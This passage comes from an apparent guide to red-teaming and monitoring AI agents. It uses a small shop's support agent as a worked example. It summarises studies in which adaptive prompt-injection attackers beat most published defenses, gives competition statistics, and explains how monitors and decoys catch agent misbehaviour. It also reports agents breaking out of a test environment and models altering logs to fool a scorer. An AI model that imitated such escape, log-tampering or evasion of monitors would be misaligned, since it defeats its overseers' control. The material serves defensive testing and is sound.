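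The test used four kinds of attacker. The first used the target model's internals to calculate which changes to a text would help the attack. The second was a model that learned by trial and error. The third was a search program in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition. All four repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and built on the best attempts.

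Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The table gives four examples:

| Defense | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell what to trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
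| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Scans text with a classifier | 0% | 71% |

Fixed attacks can make even an unprotected system look safe. They never succeeded against an agent running on GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, but the search program succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and mostly tested each defense alone, so these figures don't predict how often a whole stack would fail. They also left out designs like CaMeL, which plan before reading untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks were bound to fail against them.

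There is less evidence on controls outside the model, but it is more encouraging. *AutoDojo* (2026) tried a cheap adaptive attack on ten defenses. On one model, PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones, while some defenses that restrict the whole system still gave protection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) tested Progent, which checks tool calls. An adaptive attack designed to trick the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack.

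Narisetty and colleagues admit that a weak attack could explain their result as well as a strong defense could. Disguising the malicious request from the rule-writing model probably also made it less persuasive to the agent. They work for a company that is building security tools on the same principle, but they acknowledge that one small test can establish little. Their attacker knows the defense but can't control the software that enforces it, so a team would still need to test the case where that software has already failed.

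### How extra rounds change the result

A test that allows only one attempt will miss attackers who need several tries to adapt. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured the difference in *Adaptive Adversaries*, using 21 scenarios in which one AI model tries to make another break a rule, such as by revealing a password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests. In the first round, attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defender. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rate was still rising when the contests ended. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.

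The extra attempts helped because the attacker learned from them. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no memory won none.

Most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender had only five contests, and the defenders had no real tools, so the percentages are rough. But the shop's agent, like the defenders, sees each message without any record of the earlier ones. When Jain and colleagues let defenders remember the conversation, attack success fell from 57.4% to 31.5% on three scenarios. The shop had good reason to remove free text from its agent's notes, but ordinary code could still count each account's refused requests and pass the account to an employee after the fifth.

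Replaying old attacks is a poor substitute for developing new ones. When Jain and colleagues replayed attack sequences that had beaten one model, the sequences succeeded 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% of the time against a different one. Attacks that worked on last year's model could therefore make this year's model look much safer than it is.

### Reassuring tests that prove little

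A testing company could send the shop 5,000 attacks, honestly report that none succeeded, and still have learned almost nothing about the threat model.

A system may get a perfect score on a red-team test because the attackers were weak. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents share notes while they searched for ways to hijack another model. When the agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted in 87 scenarios with up to 150 tries and in 66 with up to 320.

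The attackers also did better when they could reuse what they had learned in earlier scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the strongest attacker in 35% of scenarios when that attacker started with no recorded strategies and kept none, but in 5% when it could save what had worked. Google researchers ran these tests on their own company's models with the outside defenses switched off, so a finished product should do better.

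The scope may also be too narrow. Most benchmarks give the attacker an obviously harmful goal, such as stealing a password. A model may refuse because the goal is obviously harmful, even though it would follow a stranger's instruction that looked innocent. Kurakin and colleagues therefore used harmless goals unrelated to the user's task. This matters to the shop, where a fraudulent refund looks exactly like a real one. Scope can also be so narrow that nothing could go wrong. In the office tasks that Narisetty and colleagues used, no attack succeeded even without a defense, because the small model they tested answered the user's question and ignored the attack. They acknowledged that this part of the test could not distinguish good defenses from bad ones.

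Withholding information from the testers also makes a system look more secure. MELON, one of the defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*, runs each task twice and compares the agent's actions. The search program beat it 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with full information. Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar effect with Gemini 4 Argon. An attacker that had failed in every scenario succeeded in 8% of them when it could read the model's reasoning.

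A failed attack may mean only that the attacker was not working properly. *RAISED* (2026) tried to test its defense with PISmith, a program that improves its attacks by learning from the results. PISmith received no useful signal to learn from, so the paper does not count its failure as evidence for the defense and claims only that the defense resists fixed attacks.

### The objection that full knowledge is unrealistic

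Few fraudsters will ever see the shop's refund code, so a company may reasonably object that testers who have read it will find weaknesses no outsider would, and that engineers will then spend months fixing them. Something similar happened at the British banks, which lost money to clerks after preparing for attacks by brilliant code-breakers.

Outsiders can learn a lot by trying, as the attackers with a memory did in the 15-round contests. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition didn't know that a defense might be present, yet people succeeded in every scenario. CAISI's attacks also worked in environments they weren't designed for. Full knowledge of the design mostly saves time, which testers need because they may have a week while a fraudster has all year. The shop's insiders and suppliers already know parts of the design.

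OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a deliberately unrealistic attacker. OpenAI lets it read the private reasoning of the browser agent it is attacking, which outsiders can't see. This advantage helps the company find weaknesses before anyone else does.

The objection is right that the success rate of fully informed testers doesn't predict how often real fraudsters will succeed. The shop could therefore add a smaller test in which outsiders start with only the support address, to find out how long they take and whether the staff notice. Under Kerckhoffs's rule, even fully informed testers don't need real passwords or keys, except in a run that assumes someone has stolen them.

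### People, automated attackers and bug bounties

*The Attacker Moves Second* provides the best direct comparison between people and software, using 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them after up to 800 tries. This comparison favors people, since hundreds of them competed against a single run of the program. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

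People may have since lost much of that lead. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks people devised in a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Automated attackers still get through. OpenAI says its automated attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps, and has used strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports.

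Automated attackers also repeat themselves. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which one program found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. Researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set. New attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger set in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The researchers think the larger set was mostly a few tricks reworded. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four comparisons. A team should therefore count different techniques instead of successful messages.

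Automated attackers can also raise their scores without revealing anything about the defense, as one of Nasr and colleagues' attackers did by repeating a phrase many times. The shop should count an attack as successful only if money moves or a record leaves its systems. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), on AI agents that search for software weaknesses, similarly recommends running each suspected attack to rule out false reports. It also reports that agents work best in a structured process with a clear scope.

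In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each weakness they report. Outsiders may try attacks the designers never considered, but they choose what to look at, so a month without reports is weak evidence of safety. Public contests are similar but usually have a fixed target and a closing date.

| Testers | Best at finding | Likely to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or hired experts | False assumptions, and attacks that combine email, phone calls and people | Rare failures that take thousands of tries | Days or weeks of pay |
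| Automated attacker | Wording that gets past the model, and new failures after an update | Techniques it never tries, and harm its scoring doesn't count | Setup and computing time, but little extra staff time for each repeat |
| Public contest | Unusual tricks against one target | Anything left out of the contest | Prizes and judging |
| Bug bounty | Flaws in the live product that nobody thought to test | Whatever outsiders find dull or unrewarding | A payment for each valid report, plus staff to check them all |

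Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a $300,000 prize fund for the company's new contest on AI agents.

The shop should probably start by paying an experienced tester for a week. Its weakest assumptions involve phone calls, employees and false claims, and a program that only rewrites emails won't test them. An automated attacker is worth running on the email-reading model whenever that model changes. A bounty can wait until somebody at the shop has time to read the reports.

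### Continuous testing by AI agents

A yearly test covers the system only as it was when tested. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) points out that each update to an agent changes how attacks can cause harm, so testing has to keep pace with releases. After its own agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI advised organizations to have AI agents continuously try to break the organizations' most important security rules, which it calls invariants because they should hold whatever else changes. One of the shop's invariants is that a refund goes only to the card used for the purchase.

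Engineers write each rule in a form that software can check, for example by comparing the card on every refund with the card on the order. An AI agent then searches for any series of actions that breaks the rule, and repeats the search whenever the system changes. When it finds one, engineers fix the flaw and keep the attack as a permanent test. OpenAI does something similar with its browser agent. It trains new versions on successful attacks and uses records of them to improve its monitoring.

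This method checks rules that somebody has already written down, so it mainly tests controls. It can refute an assumption if the rule describes the outcome and the agent may break it by any route. "No money reaches anyone who isn't owed a refund" is a better rule for this purpose than "the classifier blocks hostile emails", though it is harder to check.

An agent that is good at breaking rules needs its own threat model. The shop should run it on a copy of the system, with invented customers, no real money and credentials that work nowhere else. The copy needs more than one layer of isolation, as at OpenAI, so that a single mistake doesn't let the agent out. The agent's instructions should state what is out of bounds, tell it to stop once it has shown that a rule can be broken, and allow it to report finding nothing. Its logs should go somewhere it can't edit.

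OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task would touch. At the shop, a tripwire could be a fake password in a file the agent has no reason to open, with an alarm that goes off if anyone uses the password. Someone outside the testing team should be able to stop every run at once, and should practice doing so before the first run.

A copy may differ from the live system in a setting that affects the result, so the shop should repeat a few harmless checks on the live system, such as asking for a $1 refund to the wrong card from a test account. Before each run, the testers should register the accounts and network addresses they will use. Staff should treat an alert from anywhere else as a real attack and stop the run if a registered account does something outside the plan.

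## Working out what a red-team result shows

Suppose the shop's tester finishes a week of work and reports an attack success rate of 0.5%, meaning that about one attempt in 200 worked. The shop's owner doesn't know how skilled the tester was, how much the tester knew about the design, or how many tries a fraudster would get. She also can't tell whether a success meant a wrong reply or a stolen customer list.

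### What 272,000 attempts produced

Some of the best-documented attack success rates come from a public competition that Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used business and household tools, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

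These rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues counted every try, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Counting only the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%.

The success rate also depends on the definition of success. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the test for hiding it. A shop that pays a false refund loses the money whether or not the agent hides it, so the 16% figure would be more relevant to the shop.

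Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the conversation in which their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one message per attempt and couldn't reply to the agent. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind. That is reasonable given how much the participants knew, but they ranged from beginners to experts, and a team of experts might do much better than the average.

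### How much depends on the attacker

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much an attack success rate can change when only the attacker changes. Gray Swan ran two versions of Shade, its automated attacker, on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The newer version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

| Model | Success of older attacker | Success of newer attacker |
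|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but worse against the newer one, so a company that relied on the older attacker's results could have picked the wrong model for a strong attacker. Both versions of Shade had trained on the scenarios in the test, and these runs left out Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection, so the 90.93% is a stress-test result and does not predict what would happen in deployment.

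The result also depends on how the target is set up. When a request looks like hacking, Anthropic sometimes sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In July, before the tests included this arrangement, the older Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. By September the rate was 2.68%, with Opus 4.8 answering 57% of the requests. The rate for Sonnet 5, which the arrangement didn't affect, stayed at about 0.3%, so this safeguard against hacking requests had apparently made the system easier to hijack.

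### Why attacks carry over from stronger models to weaker ones

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, one that many models share. Attacks on weaker models can rely on simpler tricks that stronger models have learned to resist. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also gives shared weaknesses as a possible reason that an attack works on more than one model.

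A simpler explanation is also possible: an attack that beats a strong model has passed a hard test, so it is likely to be a good attack. The results fit both explanations, and 44 attacks is a small sample. Participants could also adapt a trick that worked on one model for use against another, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are.

The asymmetry means that attacks developed on a weak model are poor evidence about a strong one. It also means that if a company adds a layer in which a cheaper model checks a stronger agent, and both read the same hostile text, an attack that beats the agent may well beat the checker too.

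### The 2025 competition and later rounds

Gray Swan's 2025 competition was larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. Here too, attacks on stronger models tended to work on weaker ones.

According to Gray Swan, attack success rates in 2025 ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% by model. The 2026 range was wider at both ends, but this doesn't show that the best models had improved or the worst had declined, because the models and scenarios were different and the 2025 competition also let participants attack by chatting with the agent directly. Even within 2025, dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4%, while the paper's overall average is 12.7%, apparently because it counts user sessions instead of attempts.

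Gray Swan has continued to hold rounds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists several in 2026, the latest in August. Anthropic published results in September that use 1,804 attacks collected in the first half of the year. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran these tests, but it used publicly available versions of the other companies' models, with whatever safeguards those versions had.

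### From one attempt to many

If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.5% per attempt, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, and 500 attempts have a 92% chance.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
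|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the chance of success when some targets are much harder than others, because many attempts go to targets that almost never fail. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward its score. If they had spread their attempts evenly and the other 24 scenarios were unbreakable, the 0.5% average would mean a 1.4% success rate in each of the 13. For a scenario picked at random, the chance of success would then be 27% with 100 attempts and 35% with 500, compared with the formula's 39% and 92%. But an attacker who knew which 13 to choose from would have a 76% chance with 100 attempts.

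Measured results show the same pattern. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts, whereas the formula for independent attempts gives 38%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100 in an earlier Gray Swan test, where independent attempts would have reached 99%. Similarly, a hundred rewordings of one trick, like those Zorz described, may all fail for the same reason.

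The formula gives a figure that is too low when the attacker learns. In the 15-round contests run by Jain and colleagues, a rate based on first attempts would have left out most of the eventual successes.

An attacker can also reuse an attack that worked. One participant in the 2026 competition supplied 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A fraudster might therefore need 200 emails to find the first attack that works on the shop, but only two for the next false refund. Multiplying 0.5% by the number of emails would badly underestimate the shop's losses.

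The shop should therefore measure how often attacks succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, using a tester who can learn from each failure. The formula is still useful as a rough check on whether a small rate is small enough.

### What zero successes prove

A test with no successes can still give an upper bound on the success rate, such as the 1% for 300 attacks on the shop's layers. This 95% upper bound is the value of p at which 300 independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

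(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If no red-team attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the true success rate. This bound is weaker than it may sound, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker with 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The upper bound is also much higher if the attempts resemble one another. If the 300 attempts were 10 tricks with 30 rewordings each, and every rewording failed for the same reason as the original, the tester would have only 10 independent results, and the upper bound would be 26%.

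No attack on a browser agent running Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called "a big deal". The test allowed 10 attempts per scenario, so the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.2% if all 1,290 attempts were independent, or 2.3% if only the scenarios were. This is a good result, but it applied only with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. Without them, 3.7% of attempts succeeded.

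More attempts of the same kind can't show what a better attacker would do. In September, Anthropic said it had developed the attacks in a revised version of the browser test against an older model, Opus 4.7, so a result of zero successful attacks on that version is weaker evidence. Willison (2026) warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still break a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts, even though that record would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate. He wouldn't use such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

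### Weighting results by severity

A plain success rate counts every success equally. In the 2026 competition, making an agent hide an email about a contract deadline counted as much as making it plant a backdoor in a company's software. Averages can also hide which harms are easiest to cause. In 2025, instructions planted in outside content led agents to take forbidden actions in 36.8% of cases and to produce prohibited content in 15.9%.

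A team can weight its results by estimating the loss from each kind of success and multiplying it by the success rate. It should also multiply the loss by the upper bound on that rate. Suppose the shop's tester made 1,200 attempts, 400 to cause each of three harms, and six succeeded, which gives the 0.5% in the report.

| Harm | Successes in 400 attempts | Loss from each | Expected loss per 100 attempts | Expected loss at the 95% upper bound |
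|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reply to a customer | 5 | $10 | $13 | $26 |
| False refund | 1 | $150 | $38 | $180 |
| Stolen customer list | 0 | $50,000 | $0 | $37,000 |

The harm that no attempt caused could still be by far the most expensive, because 400 failed attempts can't rule out a success rate of 0.7%. The shop would learn more from testing the database permission directly than from running thousands of extra attempts.

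The dollar figures are rough guesses, so the shop should report the raw counts beside them. It also shouldn't rely on an average when an attack could cause a loss that would close the business. For attacks like that, the owner can decide beforehand that one success is enough to stop the launch.

### Why a fixed benchmark loses value

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* turned 4,700 attacks from the 2025 competition into a benchmark called ART. Most models failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting ART results because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the results barely distinguished one model from the next.

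Some of that improvement is probably real, but developers can also train their models against known attacks, and a model can learn to resist those without learning to resist new ones. Gray Swan gives developers who take part in the 2026 series the attacks on their own models, which helps them fix weaknesses but makes a later test with the same attacks less informative.

Testing with new attacks can show how much of an improvement extends beyond the old ones. Between July and September, Gray Swan's newer benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The September test was also the first in which some requests went to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found that this didn't make its models easier to hijack on this benchmark.

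A fixed set of attacks can also make a model look worse than it is. Participants in a red-teaming competition tailor their attacks to the models being tested, so those models usually do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that weren't in the competition. Anthropic now leaves the competition's models out of its comparisons.

The shop can still use its old attacks to check updates, but to measure progress it needs new attacks for each test, including some that the people who build the defenses never see.

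### Reporting a result to a decision-maker

Published figures often lack the information buyers need to compare products. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 didn't show how attack success varied between kinds of task or rose with repeated attempts. VentureBeat later compared four AI companies and found that they used different tests, so a lower percentage from one company doesn't necessarily mean a safer product.

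Red teams should also report how well the system does its ordinary work. In Reflection's tests, attacks on the model Nemotron 3 Ultra rarely succeeded, partly because the model completed few tasks even when nobody was attacking it.

The shop's tester could replace "0.5%" with something like this:

> From November 30 to December 4, 2026, one experienced tester who had read the full design made 1,200 attempts by email against a copy of the support agent, with all safeguards on. The tester used 20 different techniques and could learn from each failure. Five attempts caused a wrong reply and one caused a false refund of $150. None exposed another customer's order, but the 400 attempts aimed at doing so can't rule out a success rate of 0.7%, or a higher one if similar attempts fail for the same reason. The agent handled 94 of 100 ordinary requests correctly. The test did not cover phone calls,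 dishonest employees or a hostile supplier. We recommend keeping automatic refunds under the $3,000 daily cap, not connecting the agent to the full customer database until an engineer has tested its permissions, and repeating the test when the model or the refund rules change.

The owner can accept or reject each recommendation without knowing any statistics. The full list of techniques, including the ones that failed, belongs in an appendix for the next tester.

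## Monitoring the assumptions and revising the threat model

The tester's report describes the support agent as it was during one week. Later the shop may switch models, hire staff or add a tool, and any of these could make a tested assumption false. Most monitoring is designed to detect attacks, so it would miss an assumption that had become false.

Attack monitoring looks for attempts to do harm, such as an email with hidden instructions. Assumption monitoring looks for signs that the threat model no longer describes the system, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Suppose the payment company introduces gift card refunds and turns them on for every shop. Attack monitoring has nothing to detect, but the shop's second assumption, that refunds go only to the card that paid, is now false. Fraudsters may take months to discover this, which would give the shop time to fix the problem if somebody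 is checking the assumptions.

A blocked attack can also be evidence against an assumption. The attempts that failed on July 6 showed that OpenAI's repair was working, but also that its agents were still looking for a way out.

### What to log for each assumption

In the redesigned support agent, no model reads text from the order database, so the shop can delete assumption 4. For the other seven, it decides in advance what to log, when to respond and who does so:

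| No. | Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Who responds | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person writing is the customer. | Requests that follow a change of email address, and customers' complaints | Three such requests in a week, or one complaint about a refund nobody asked for | Head of support | Hold replies on the account and phone the customer on the original number. |
| 2 | Refunds go only to the card that paid. | The card on each refund, from the payment company | One mismatch | Payments engineer | Stop all automatic refunds. |
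| 3 | The agent reads only the orders of the customer it is answering. | The customer number on every record the database returns | One record of another customer | Database administrator | Stop the agent and cancel its credentials. |
| 5 | Small refunds cannot add up to a serious loss. | The daily total, and refunds with no returned parcel | $2,500 in a day, or 10 missing parcels in a week | Finance manager | Send all refund requests to employees. |
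| 6 | Replies are the only way text leaves the shop. | Connections from the agent and its tools | One unlisted address | Platform engineer | Disconnect the tool and stop the agent. |
| 7 | An outsider working alone cannot take over the shop's network. | Use of a decoy password, and the review date | One use, or a missed date | Platform engineer | After a use, stop the agent and change every real password. After a missed date, review the assumption. |
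| 8 | The agent does not deliberately hide what it has done. | Refunds in the payment company's records that are missing from the agent's log | One refund still missing after an hour | Platform engineer | Stop the agent and copy both logs. |

If an assumption rules something out, a single case refutes it, so the alert threshold is one case. Assumption 5 concerns an amount, so the shop has to know what a normal week looks like before it can choose a threshold. An alert at $2,500 is above the $2,000 of a busy day but leaves time to act before the $3,000 cap makes honest customers wait.

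Everyone who responds to these alerts and the support employee on duty may stop the agent without asking. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after the Hugging Face incident. Staff who receive its most severe alerts can end the experiment themselves, and the company is working on software that will end it if nobody answers. The shop's software could likewise pause refunds after 30 minutes without a response. Refunds already wait a day, so a false alarm would cause customers little inconvenience. Restarting should require the assumption's owner and the finance manager to agree in writing on what has changed since the alert.

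The Frontier Model Forum calls the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, a natural place for logging because the agent's actions pass through it. But a harness log won't include a phone call that changes a customer's address, so the shop also needs records from the support desk and the payment company. The agent shouldn't be able to edit any of these logs or records. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to fool the automated scorer. The attempts it saw to falsify records of tool use didn't affect the logs its monitors read.

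### Decoys and traffic that should never occur

A decoy password, like the tripwire suggested for red-team runs, is also useful in everyday operation. The shop could leave one labeled as the refund system's login in a settings file on the agent's server. If anyone tries it, the refund system rejects it and alerts the platform engineer. Employees have no reason to use it, so the alert probably means that an intruder has read the file or that the agent is looking for access it wasn't given. The engineer should stop the agent before working out which happened.

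Alerts on traffic that should never occur work in much the same way. The order-lookup tool should contact only the order database, so a simple rule can report any other connection, including one that the network blocks. Another rule can report any refund request that doesn't come from the refund code. These rules don't depend on recognizing an attack, so they are useful against methods nobody has seen before. Two of OpenAI's alerts last summer were similar, one for the probing on June 27 and one for the unusual activity on July 19. Detection worked on both days, but the response on June 27 failed.

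An attacker who suspects a decoy can avoid it. Decoys also won't catch a customer who lies about a broken lamp, because that fraud uses only permitted steps. Months without an alert may mean only that the alarm is broken, so the platform engineer should try the decoy password once a month, without warning colleagues, and check that the alert arrives and somebody acts on it.

### Why most alerts are false

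Suppose a much larger retailer runs a similar agent, which takes 100,000 actions a day, and one of those actions is hostile. A monitor detects 95% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. On an average day:

real alerts = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms = 99,999 × 0.005 ≈ 500

Only about one alert in 530 is real. When hostile actions are very rare, even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real alerts, which is known as the base-rate problem. At five minutes each, 500 alerts a day would take about 42 hours to review. Reviewers would probably stop reading them carefully, as people do with approval requests.

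Better detection would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. Even if the monitor caught every hostile action, only one alert in 501 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would help much more, raising the share to about one in 54.

The retailer can cut false alarms with staged review, where a slower check follows a fast filter, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic reports that the slower check cleared about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the correct ones.

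It can also narrow the agent's permissions, so that fewer actions need checking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. An AI reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three cases reached a person.

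The table applies both changes to the retailer. It assumes that 7.2% of actions need checking, as in the Codex sample, and that the second check clears 95% of false alarms and keeps 90% of real alerts.

| Arrangement | Actions checked daily | False alarms daily | Hostile actions caught | False alarms for each real alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 100,000 | 500 | 95% | 526 |
| Staged review | 100,000 | 25 | 85.5% | 29 |
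| Narrower permissions | 7,200 | 36 | 95% | 38 |
| Both | 7,200 | 2 | 85.5% | 2 |

With both changes, a person could read every alert properly. But the staged review misses about one hostile action in seven, compared with one in 20 for the single monitor, so the retailer still needs to limit the damage from missed actions.

The lower two rows also depend on the agent being unable to do serious harm through unchecked actions. If its permissions let it pay false refunds, exempting refunds from review hides the false ones without preventing them. The calculation is pessimistic in another respect, because it treats the attack as a single action. An attack that takes 20 actions gives the monitor more chances to catch it, and the software can group the alerts by customer so that a reviewer reads one case instead of 20.

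Decoys avoid most of this problem. Suppose one intruder gets in each day, a decoy catches one in five, and an employee sets it off by mistake once a month. In 30 days, the decoy would produce about six real alerts and one false one. It misses far more intruders than the monitor does, but each alert warrants a much faster response.

The shop's own agent takes perhaps 3,000 actions a day, so the single monitor would raise about 15 false alarms. The shop could just about handle that many, but the rules in its assumption table should raise far fewer.

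### How well monitors of agent actions work

The best public figures come from the developers of coding agents, who mostly tested their own products:

| Monitor | Test | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, fast filter alone | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorized | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, both checks | The same 52 actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, both checks | 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | 5.7% | 0.4% |
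| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its authority | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The false alarm rates come from separate samples of ordinary use. Their definitions differ, so the table can't show which product is better. Codex's 0.9% is the share of requests that the reviewer denied although users had approved them. Users approve nearly everything, so some of those denials may have been correct.

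The 17% is the most relevant figure for an agent that overreaches because it comes from real actions, but the sample is only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 0.7% covers only attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data to outsiders. When Trębacz and colleagues included other kinds, such as destructive deletions, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. They add that most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decision.

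Outside testers have also helped improve these monitors. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve auto mode. Auto mode's miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A team that changes a monitor should therefore rerun the attacks the old version caught.

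Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tested coding agents against hidden instructions in 720 attempts. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% without it. The Claude result is weak evidence for auto mode, because these attacks almost never worked on the Claude models even without it. The drop from 19.03% to 5.83% is better evidence that reviewing actions helps, though OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

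Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security, because red-teamers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also reviews only the actions an agent asks to take outside its sandbox. An agent hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

Some of those risks call for monitors that read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Anthropic treats monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions as complementary. Bad intentions may appear in the reasoning before any action looks dangerous, while a rule about actions still works if the reasoning is misleading. However, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

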